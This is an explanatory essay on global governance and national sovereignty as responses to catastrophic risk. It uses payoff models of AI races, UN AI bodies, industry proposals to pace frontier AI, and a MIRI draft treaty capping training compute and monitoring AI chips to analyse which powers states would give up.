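# Global governance and the surrender of national sovereignty as a response to catastrophic risk

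## Sovereignty and dangers that cross borders

Global governance, in the broadest sense, is any arrangement for managing problems across borders, with or without a central authority. Since the first atomic bombs, scientists, philosophers and politicians have proposed more of it as a defence against dangers that no state can keep out. The proposals range from regular talks between governments to a world government. Many would require states to give up some of their sovereignty, the recognised right to make the final decisions within their own territory.

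A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills or ruins a large share of humanity. The risk is existential if humanity could never recover. Nuclear war is the oldest man-made example. Smoke from burning cities could dim sunlight and cut harvests in countries that took no part in the fighting. If an engineered virus escaped from a laboratory, air passengers could carry it abroad before anyone showed symptoms. Another example is loss of control over a superintelligence, an AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call this a public cost because it threatens both the developer and its rival. Nobody knows how likely it is. Roussel and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe in a race at 15%, relying on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome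 that bad. They also warn that such surveys are highly uncertain.

In all three cases a decision in one capital can ruin a country whose own government has made no mistake.

### Four meanings of sovereignty

The core meaning of the word, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty*, is supreme authority within a territory. That sounds like something a state either has or lacks. The political scientist Stephen Krasner took it apart. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, distinguished four meanings that writers tend to run together:

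- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states as an independent territory that can make agreements.
- Vattelian sovereignty, after the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is freedom from outside authority. Many writers call it Westphalian.
- Domestic sovereignty is the authority of a government at home and its ability to make that authority effective.
- Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control what crosses the border: goods, money, people, ideas, germs.

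Krasner calls these "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together", and his cases support the claim. Somalia in the late 1990s could not regulate its own borders, yet no outsider was trying to run its institutions. During the Cold War, the eastern European states had full international recognition but very little freedom from Moscow.

A treaty can therefore reduce one of the four and leave the rest alone. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a court outside the state can issue rulings that bind it, and these have changed detention practices in Belgium and trial procedures in Sweden. Sweden lost some freedom from outside authority but remained a recognised state with a working government and control of its borders. Many treaties limit sovereignty less than that. Krasner argues that a state keeps its autonomy if it promises only to change a policy, since no outsider gains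 authority inside it. On this view, merely promising not to build biological weapons leaves all four unchanged, while giving foreign inspectors the right to enter a laboratory reduces the state's freedom from outside authority.

Control of borders differs from the other kinds of sovereignty because a state can lose it without signing any agreement. Krasner gives the example of public health, where people travel so fast that a government may keep every legal right over its border and still fail to keep a disease out. An inspection treaty could then take away some of a state's autonomy but restore some of its control. Much of the case for stronger global governance depends on that exchange being worthwhile.

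### Limiting, delegating, pooling and surrendering

What a state gives up depends on the form of the arrangement as well as its subject. If a state with nuclear weapons promises to stop testing them, it limits its own power and carries out the promise itself. If it lets an international agency inspect its test sites, it delegates a task but can still end the arrangement. If it accepts that a council will set the size of its arsenal by majority vote, it pools the power, because the other members can outvote it and it is still bound by the result. The European Union's qualified majority voting works this way. If it hands its warheads and the plants that make them to a world force, it surrenders the power, because it can no longer take it back on its own.

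Whether a state has surrendered sovereignty in this sense depends on whether it can leave the arrangement, both lawfully and in practice. The practical side is easy to overlook. Greece lost a war with Turkey in 1897 and could not pay its debts. To obtain new loans, it accepted a commission with one member from each major power. The commission had absolute control over several sources of revenue, including the salt, petroleum and match monopolies, the tobacco duties and the customs at Piraeus. Greece was still recognized as a state, but one member of its parliament said the commission suspended the country's independence. Greece probably could not have removed the commission without losing the credit it needed.

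### The Wimbledon judgment

Lawyers' standard reply to the worry that treaties erode sovereignty comes from the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923). In March 1921 the *Wimbledon*, an English steamer chartered by a French company, reached the Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Poland and Russia were still formally at war and Germany was neutral, so the canal authorities turned the ship away. It lost eleven days waiting and two more on the detour through the Danish straits. Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued under Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles, which obliged Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it.

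Germany argued that it could not have renounced its neutrality in advance, because neutrality was an essential part of its sovereignty. The judges rejected this. They reasoned that any such treaty restricts how a state may use its sovereign rights, but that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by accepting the restriction, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". They pointed to the Suez and Panama canals, where states had accepted partial limits that were meant to be permanent. Schücking (1923), the German judge, wrote separately that a burden of this kind on a state's territory should limit its sovereignty as little as possible. The majority agreed that such limits should be read narrowly when a treaty's meaning is in doubt, but found the meaning of Article 380 clear.

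The argument is a good reply to anyone who holds that a sovereign state cannot bind itself, but it gives much less support to the larger proposals for global governance. The judges had in mind a promise to do, or not to do, "a particular act". A state that accepts majority votes on matters nobody has yet thought of is making a far less definite promise, and the judgment gives little guidance on whether that is wise.

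A state can also give up its right to make treaties by signing one. The United Nations' *Law of Treaties* (1952), in the yearbook of the International Law Commission, quotes the Wimbledon sentence with approval. It adds that protected states usually have no capacity to make treaties, because the protecting state concludes treaties for them.

Germany's duty came from a peace treaty that it signed after defeat, under the threat of renewed war. Krasner holds that legal sovereignty is consistent with any agreement so long as nobody coerced the state into it, which makes the leading case on sovereign consent an awkward example.

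### Consent, vetoes and withdrawal

Consent matters so much in international law because no legislature stands above the states, so rules usually get their force from the agreement of those they bind. A treaty therefore does not bind a state that has not joined it. Customary law, which grows out of general practice, is a partial exception. It can bind states that never signed anything, though a state that objected to a rule from the start can usually escape it. For most dangers, it does little harm if a few states stay out, but a catastrophic danger may come from a laboratory in one of those states.

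A veto lets a state take part in a collective decision while keeping the power to stop it. The United Nations Security Council can pass resolutions that bind all 193 UN members, but each of its five permanent members can block any decision that isn't procedural. The other 188 states have therefore pooled authority over peace and security, while the five have given up very little.

The right to withdraw protects a state after a decision has been made. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most of the world from acquiring nuclear weapons, allows a party to leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Greece's military regime used a similar right to leave the Council of Europe when it faced expulsion over human rights. Being able to leave makes joining less risky, so more states may join. But it also makes the obligation weakest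 for the state that most wants to break it, and the other states may have no protection beyond the notice period.

### Why states race, in numbers

States can stay outside an agreement, and they may even race towards a danger that all of them would rather avoid. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Suppose that two states, A and B, each choose to restrain a dangerous technology or to race for it. The payoffs here and below are illustrative, with A's listed first, and higher is better.

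| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraint. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraint. Racing is better for A by 1 either way, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the result depends only on how the payoffs rank. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes the same point about its own payoff table for an AI race.

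A promise alone changes nothing here. Now let someone catch a racer with probability *d* and impose a cost *F*. Racing alone is then worth 4 − *dF* on average, and restraint pays once

*d* × *F* > 1.

The penalty must exceed 2 if the chance of detection is one in two, and 10 if it is one in ten. If the penalty applies to every state that races, the same threshold makes restraint the better choice even when the other state races. But if only the other state can impose the penalty, and it is racing too, there is no one to impose it.

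Raising *d* and raising *F* involve different losses of sovereignty. To raise *d*, outsiders need to see what a state is doing. Satellites can show some of this, but checking a small laboratory or a computer program requires people on the ground with access to buildings and records. States have a serious reason to resist. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) attribute the scarcity of arms control to the need for monitoring that reveals enough to show compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the state's security. To raise *F*, somebody must have the power to punish the state, such as by cutting off its trade or destroying its facilities. The less access a state allows, the more of that power the arrangement needs. It may not be available at all against a great power with a veto.

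The demand for *F* depends on the payoff of 4 for racing alone, which may be far too high for some technologies. Suppose the racer also endangers itself, so that racing alone is worth only 2.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A now does best to restrain as well, 3 against 2. If B races, A still prefers to race, 2 against 1. Both outcomes are stable, and which one comes about depends on what each state expects of the other. Writers call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B restrains. Restraint is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), racing is worth 2, and restraint wins once *p* exceeds one half. Raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 and one quarter is enough. (A self-inflicted danger ought to lower the other payoffs too. If it pushed the value of a mutual race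 below that of restraining alone, a state would restrain whatever its rival did.)

In this version, each state needs assurance that the other will keep its promise, but no one has to be able to punish a state that breaks its promise. Inspection may still be necessary, and would require some access to territory, but the arrangement can do without *F*, which was the larger demand on sovereignty.

Whether a real danger fits this second table is disputed. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence fits it. They start from the racers' premise that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. They add that losing control of the system would threaten the state that built it, and that if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overturn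 their own democracy. They conclude that verification could sustain restraint even if it were far from perfect.

One of their examples shows how much the decision to build superintelligence depends on what a country believes. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. To change that decision, a treaty would have to lower its estimate of the chance that China will build to below 10%, which the treaty could do without penalizing anyone.

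*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates when the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the harm from a catastrophe, and *q* the chance that whoever builds the system loses control of it. If nobody builds, the payoff is zero. Building alone stops being attractive when *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. The argument is weakest on *W* because, as a commenter on the post pointed out, a leader who expects superintelligence to end ageing may see winning as the difference between death and an indefinitely long life.

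Roussel and his co-authors add the chance of overtaking a rival. In their model, a state that pauses is safe but slower. If two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is fairly little doubt about the technology, a mutual pause becomes stable once losing control would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. That ratio must reach about 8.9 before each state would pause even against a racing rival. Between those values the states are in a trust dilemma, in which each would pause only if it expected the other to pause. When one state is well ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races, because the laggard sees its one chance to catch up. Assurance does not help in that case. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but anyone can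 check the formulas.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a simpler model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They find that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived costs exceed the advantage of being first, though states may still race. The two countries in their model have the same information and see the same risks, but real governments often do not. Suppose A values racing alone at 2, while B values it at 4 because it thinks the danger is exaggerated. B races whatever A does, and if A knows this, it races too. Unless someone changes B's mind, assurance is not enough, and *d* times *F* has to exceed 1 for B after all.

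## What "global governance" and "global cooperation" can mean

The term "global governance" can refer to inspectors who make it more likely that a country breaking an agreement is caught, or to a world police force that could punish that country. Most writers also apply it to a yearly conference where no one makes any commitments. Two governments can therefore both call for global governance of a danger and still disagree about every power they would have to give up.

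### Where the term came from

The American political scientist James Rosenau used "governance" to describe the order that exists among states even though nobody rules them. In *Governance without Government* (1992), which he edited with Ernst-Otto Czempiel, he distinguished it from government. A government has formal authority and police powers, so it can keep working when most people oppose its policies. Governance is any system of rule that gets things done, including informal understandings. It doesn't need police powers, but it works only if the majority accepts it, or at least the most powerful of those it affects. That condition is a serious limit for catastrophic risk, because governance in Rosenau's sense cannot compel a great power that refuses to cooperate.

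Three years later the Commission on Global Governance, an international group led by the Swedish politician Ingvar Carlsson and the former Commonwealth secretary-general Shridath Ramphal, published its report. *Our Global Neighbourhood* (1995) defined governance as the sum of "the many ways individuals and institutions, public and private, manage their common affairs", including both bodies with power to enforce compliance and informal arrangements. The chairmen insisted in their foreword that they were not proposing a world government, but the commission did want to phase out the Security Council veto and give the United Nations its own volunteer force. Readers could not have inferred these recommendations from the definition, which is broad enough to cover a trade association.

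Lawrence Finkelstein, another political scientist, complained in *What Is Global Governance?* (1995) that the term seemed to cover "virtually anything". He suspected that scholars used it because they did not know what to call what was going on. He defined it as governing, without sovereign authority, relationships that cross national frontiers. This definition is narrower in one useful respect, because it excludes world government, which would have sovereign authority. Many people who attack global governance have world government in mind.

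In *What Happened to the Idea of World Government* (2009), Thomas Weiss recalled that 111 members of the US House of Representatives, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, sponsored a resolution in 1949 to develop the United Nations into a world federation. Half a century later, scholars risked looking naive if they raised the idea, and they wrote about global governance instead. Weiss thought this was a loss, because advocates of world government had described a goal, while scholars of global governance mostly described how the world already got by and lost the habit of asking whether that was enough.

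"Global cooperation" has a more settled meaning. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane held that governments cooperate when they adjust their policies to one another's preferences through coordination. He contrasted this with harmony, in which each government's self-interested policy already suits the others, so none has to change course. If two rivals each decline to build superintelligence purely out of fear of losing control of it, they are in harmony and need no agreement. Keohane's definition does not mention authority, so it covers both two presidents who exchange promises and European Union members who accept the result of a majority vote.

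### A scale of seven steps

It helps to sort arrangements by the power that leaves the state, whatever their supporters call them.

| Step | What the state gives up | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Talks and shared science | Time, and any facts it volunteers | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| 2. Soft law | The freedom to ignore a standard without embarrassment | OECD principles on AI (2019); Bletchley Declaration on AI safety (2023) |
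| 3. Treaties that states carry out themselves | The legal right to do what the treaty forbids | Biological Weapons Convention (1972); SALT I (1972) |
| 4. Treaties with international inspection | The right to keep outsiders away from certain sites | Nuclear safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty; Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) |
| 5. Bodies that can outvote a state | The last word on the subjects the body covers | European Union; Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987), in part |
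| 6. Enforcement against unwilling states | The ability to refuse | Security Council measures against Iraq (1990–91) |
| 7. A monopoly of force or of a technology | The means of acting alone | None; the United States proposed one for atomic energy in 1946 |

Adding inspectors to a treaty is a bigger change than it may seem, because a state that lets international inspectors into its sites gives up some of its Vattelian sovereignty. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Under SALT I, the first agreement to limit American and Soviet nuclear missiles, each side counted the other's launchers with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's counting, so neither had to admit foreign inspectors.

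A single treaty can occupy two steps. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can vote to speed up the cuts to a chemical already on the list. The vote needs a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries, and the new schedule binds every party, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical to the list, however, requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

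Iraq is the clearest case of enforcement. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council imposed a trade embargo and then authorised force. After Iraq's defeat, the Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons under inspection. But the Council had no troops, and a coalition led by the United States did the fighting. Enforcement of this kind differs from a monopoly of force because an enforcer that borrows national armies can act only while the states that own them are willing.

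The scale has limits. It measures the depth of a transfer but not its breadth, so a government may care less about losing a vote on fishing quotas than about letting one inspector into a weapons laboratory. An arrangement may also be at different steps for different countries, as the Security Council is for its five veto-holders and for all other states. And a weaker state can lose some of its independence without any global governance being created, if a powerful state coerces it without using an international body.

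### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations' two AI bodies, which the General Assembly created by resolution in August 2025, are at the bottom of the scale. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The Assembly asked them for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they may not tell governments how to respond to the dangers they describe. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting at which governments and others discuss such findings. The first two meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military uses of AI.

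Neither body can inspect a laboratory or issue an order. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in early 2026 over the objections of the United States. A vote transfers power only if the outvoted countries must comply with the result, and this one placed no obligation on the United States.

The resolution sets out the panel's size, reports and meeting dates. It does not specify what should happen if the experts conclude that a line of research could kill millions of people, so governments would decide for themselves how to respond to the report.

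### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their central request, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, was for the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that countries would need if they wanted to set the speed of automated AI development, which is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

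Their reason, quoted in Reece (2026), was that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight. Such an option might never be used, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause.

The signatories specify whom they are asking, the US government, and which activity worries them, but little else. They do not say which countries would take part, whether "governance tools" means a code of conduct or an inspectorate, or who would decide when to slow down. A government could satisfy the request by paying for research on verification or by negotiating the charter of an agency with power over every large data centre on earth.

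The think tank IFP has turned the request into recommendations at the modest end of that range. It wants the US to use its AI talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability, a form of soft law, and to prepare verification measures for later inspections. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to cooperate on technical work.

### Amodei's plan

Two months after signing the letter, Amodei set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where there are legal obstacles. Finally, democratic governments would "attempt to coordinate" with authoritarian ones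 "to the extent this is possible". Amodei added that pacing does not mean halting model training.

The evaluators are the most concrete part of the plan, and Anthropic promised to admit them whatever its competitors did. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors usually work for the bank's own government or central bank, and evaluators like them would inspect a company without any state losing power. That would change if Chinese evaluators worked in Californian laboratories and American ones in Hangzhou, but Amodei does not settle this in his outline.

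The third part is higher up the scale. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, reports that Amodei describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One of them is a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve their successors, modelled on SALT. The columnist objects that a satellite can count missiles but cannot tell whether a data centre is training an AI system's successor or answering questions about recipes. If that is right, the comparison with SALT leaves out a transfer of power. Each side could check compliance with SALT from orbit, but a speed limit on AI would probably require foreign inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the data centres.

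In a later passage, quoted in Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026), Amodei also says that any American slowdown must be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, since a longer one would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Shultz, who is hostile to the plan, replies that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI, and that Amodei is provoking the country whose help the United States most needs. Under Amodei's plan, Americans would have the authority to judge the size of the lead and to end the slowdown.

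In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated the third part in November as American coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. His five principles, which include audits and speed limits, are for legislation that a country could pass on its own. Despite the phrase "global coordination", then, nearly all the authority in his plan would stay with national governments. The firmest commitments so far come from companies.

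The word "global" is also doubtful. The Toda Peace Institute criticised an earlier proposal by Amodei for a coalition of democracies as governance by a closed group of states, with universal membership a distant hope. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people outside the coalition just as much. This is a reasonable criticism of the middle part of the new plan, but rules for the few countries that can build frontier systems might do a great deal of good before the rest of the world joined.

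### Why the wording stays loose

People may use such loose wording because it holds coalitions together. The response to Amodei's essay fits this explanation well. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it within days, but Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, found little engagement with the details. Leicht pointed out that the industry had yet to agree on whether pacing would limit the capabilities of models, the allocation of computing power, or the split of resources between running current systems and developing new ones. Support for the word "pace" came quickly because nobody yet had to choose among these limits, each of which would hurt some companies more than others.

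The letter fits the same pattern. By mid-September it had nearly 1,400 signatories from competing companies. A researcher who wants better monitoring and one who wants a binding treaty could both sign it. If the organisers had called for an international agency with inspectors, they would probably have lost some of those who want better monitoring.

That does not prove that anyone was vague on purpose to collect signatures. Fortune (2026), which calls the letter "notably careful and slightly vague", suggests that its drafters may have had regulators in mind. Export controls had recently led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of another after officials reviewed its capabilities. A more innocent reason is that it would be hard to draft an inspectorate's powers before knowing what inspectors could detect, and Singer describes the science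 of verification as nascent.

Loose wording also lets opponents answer a proposal for talks as though it were a proposal for central control. For example, a month after the Assembly created the UN bodies, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". The bodies produce a non-prescriptive report and hold an annual meeting, so that description of them is wrong. It could instead be a warning about what they might become, but anyone who makes that prediction needs to explain how they would go from giving advice to giving orders.

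The letter was exaggerated less, and not by an opponent. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the employees wanted "an international framework capable of throttling AI development". They had asked for tools to pace development, and such tools could certainly throttle it. But a framework suggests an institution with the authority to use them, and the letter does not mention one. A critic may fairly object that people who build such tools usually expect someone to use them, and the letter's supporters have not said who would.

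Chinese critics have a better textual case against Amodei. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, which saw the essay as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of AI governance. The charge of shutting China out is hard to reconcile with a plan whose last part is coordination with China. The charge of hegemony has some basis, because Amodei wants to preserve the American lead and keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands. That part of his plan is rivalry between states, and it would leave American sovereignty intact.

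### Four questions for any proposal

Labels such as "pacing", "coordination" and "governance" will not settle these disputes, but the answers to four questions usually will.

1. **Who decides?** This covers both the person who writes the rule and the person who judges whether someone has broken it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, presses the point against Amodei, whose company was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when he proposed to slow it. Karpf doubts that an industry in that position should police itself.
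2. **Can a state be outvoted, and does the result then bind it?** Only a yes to both halves means that states have pooled power.
3. **Can it leave?** A legal right to go is not enough if the state, like Greece under its debt commission, could not afford to use it.
4. **What happens to those who refuse?** They may be states that never joined or members that stopped complying. A proposal with no answer relies on persuasion, however strict its rules.

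The last question exposes a gap in Amodei's plan. He would keep the chip controls while seeking an agreement, but they give China no reason to sign unless he would relax them in return. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, tries to supply a reason. He expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so he would have the United States use "the threat of throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. The threat is a response to China's refusal, but one great power would be using it against another, with no common authority over them.

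| | Who decides | Can a state be outvoted and bound? | Can it leave? | What happens to those who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | Experts report, and each government draws its own conclusions | No | It can stay away | Nothing |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei's plan, as applied to China | Washington and Beijing, by agreement | No | Not stated | Chip controls continue, and any American slowdown ends before the lead runs out |
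| Montreal Protocol | The parties together | Yes, on the pace of cuts to listed chemicals | Yes, after four years as a party and a year's notice | Parties restrict trade in the chemicals with non-parties |
| Security Council | Fifteen members, five of them with a veto | Yes, except those five | The UN Charter has no exit clause, though Indonesia left in 1965 and returned in 1966 | Sanctions or force, if no permanent member objects |

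## Which powers states would give up

The letter and Amodei's plan leave so many of the four questions open that a government could not work out from them what it would lose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is far more specific. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group whose researchers think superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, and its fifteen articles include thresholds, deadlines and voting rules. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people go on using existing AI. Scher and colleagues call their figures guesses and expect governments to rewrite the text, but it is detailed enough to show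 which powers states would give up and where those powers would go.

### What inspectors may already do

The draft treaty takes many of its clauses from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on the same two treaties.

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare its nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of it goes into bombs. The agency monitors more than 700 facilities, using about 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Under a further protocol from 1997, inspectors can look for undeclared material and interview the people who run a plant. The five recognised nuclear powers do not have to open their weapons programmes to the agency.

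The Chemical Weapons Convention treats its members more equally. Each must declare and destroy its weapons and the plants that made them, and members have declared 97 such plants. Inspectors also visit ordinary factories that handle certain listed chemicals. Any member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any site it names on another member's territory. It goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it.

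A state can leave either treaty on about three months' notice, and it keeps its reactors and chemical factories when it goes.

### Two states in charge

Under Article III of the MIRI draft, an Executive Council governs the agreement, and at first its only members are the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the Council as consisting of these two countries "initially and perhaps ultimately". The Council approves challenge inspections, sets policy and appoints the head of the Coalition Technical Body, whose staff track chips, test models and update the technical limits. The two members also fund the regular budget.

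The Council can act only by consensus, and either of its two members can veto what the technical body decides. The other parties have no vote, though the Council may invite some of them to its debates, and all of them may attend a review conference every three years. An amendment takes effect as soon as the two members agree on it. They must send the other parties an explanation but don't need their consent. Neither of the older treaties lets two members amend it for everyone else, and an amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

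No state would pool its powers under this draft, because the United States and China could never be outvoted and the other parties would have no vote. Those other parties would be delegating a power to the Council if they could take it back by leaving, and surrendering it if they could not.

Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement because it reflects where AI is developed. They also want the agreement's leaders to be able to change it quickly, which is easier with two members than with 190. They leave open whether other powerful states could negotiate a place on the Council.

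### Training and chips

Under Article IV, each party must forbid anyone in its jurisdiction to train an AI model using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP). By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit, and about 30 had exceeded 10^25. The ban would therefore stop the leading companies from training successors to their current models by the usual methods. They could keep running their current models, but could not put more than 10^23 operations into improving them.

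Anyone who wants to train a model using between 10^22 and 10^24 operations must first report the plan, hand over the training code and give the technical body supervised access to the data. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list and needs written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. Either inspector could stop a French company from training a modest model, and the French government could not overrule the decision. Below 10^22 operations, nobody needs permission. The technical body can also make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the 10^24 limit.

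States have agreed to numerical caps before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and in the naval treaty of 1922 the great powers accepted limits that required them to scrap dozens of large warships. Those caps applied to weapons that governments owned, but this one applies mainly to commercial products. An ordinary party would also be promising to obey a cap that others can lower. The head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, and the change lasts thirty days unless the Council extends it.

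Articles V and VII deal with AI chips. Any set with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must go into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Each state has 120 days to find and register all such clusters on its territory. After that, it must give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, and the technical body must approve the move. A broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction.

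States would have to accept continuous monitoring inside data centres by inspectors, cameras or instruments. If the technical body could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Private owners would keep their property. A large data centre could stay where it is, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a shared site and use it remotely. Military and intelligence sites could have fewer visits from foreigners and more automatic monitoring.

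Nuclear safeguards are a close precedent for most of this, since the IAEA already keeps cameras and seals in civilian plants. The draft goes further in one optional measure, a mechanism on the chips that would let the Council disable them remotely. IAEA inspectors can report a problem at a reactor, but they can't shut the reactor down remotely. The mechanism would also affect states unequally. Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States and China could each veto an order to disable their own chips, but Japan could not.

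### Why a limit on computing needs a ban on research

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed limit on training gets weaker over time. Scher and colleagues assume that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. They take this rate from a 2024 estimate by Ho and co-authors. After *t* years, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^24 / 3^*t*. That reaches 10^22 when 3^*t* = 100, so

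*t* = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

From then on, a developer could train the forbidden model without telling anyone. The limit of 16 H100s would weaken in the same way. According to the paper's calculations, a cluster of that size, running at realistic but optimistic efficiency, would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. The table extends the paper's figures at the threefold rate.

| Years from now | Operations needed for what takes 10^24 today | Time on 16 H100s | Cluster that would still need two years |
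|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 0.6 |
| 4.2 | 10^22 | 7 days | 0.16 |

The last column shows how far the technical body would have to lower its size limit to get the same protection. After two and a half years, it would have to monitor single chips. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so after about four years inspectors would have to start checking people's homes. MIRI doubts that this is possible and thinks it would be wrong anyway.

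The threefold rate is the least certain part of the calculation. If the true rate is twofold, the gap between the two thresholds closes in 6.6 years, and if it is tenfold, the gap closes in two. The limit becomes less effective in each case, and the rate determines only how long governments have. Progress also comes in jumps. By Ho's estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another discovery of that size would shorten the 4.2 years to 2.4, perhaps with no warning. A different approach to AI might need far less computing from the start.

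The historical rate comes from years in which companies were free to test their ideas at any scale. A cap would end that freedom, so even without a ban on research it might slow progress on methods that work only in very large models. Researchers would still come up with ideas that they can test on small ones.

Article VIII therefore restricts research that would greatly increase the general capabilities of AI or cut the computing it needs. It also covers work on training across many sites, better AI chips and better ways of making them. Some of this work could continue under supervision, but parties may not fund, publish or teach the rest. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal if it does not advance general capabilities. A division of the technical body decides where the boundaries lie. Every party has a representative in this division, but the draft does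 not include a voting rule for it, and either Council member can veto its decisions.

Under Article IX, each government must set up or empower an agency that punishes violations at home. American and Chinese officials may also interview scientists who used to work on restricted topics or who now work on neighbouring ones, and the scientist's own government may oversee the interview. The two powers may keep track of where these people work and place auditors in organisations that look risky. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Those numbers are manageable, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and many of them presumably work on neighbouring topics and could be interviewed too.

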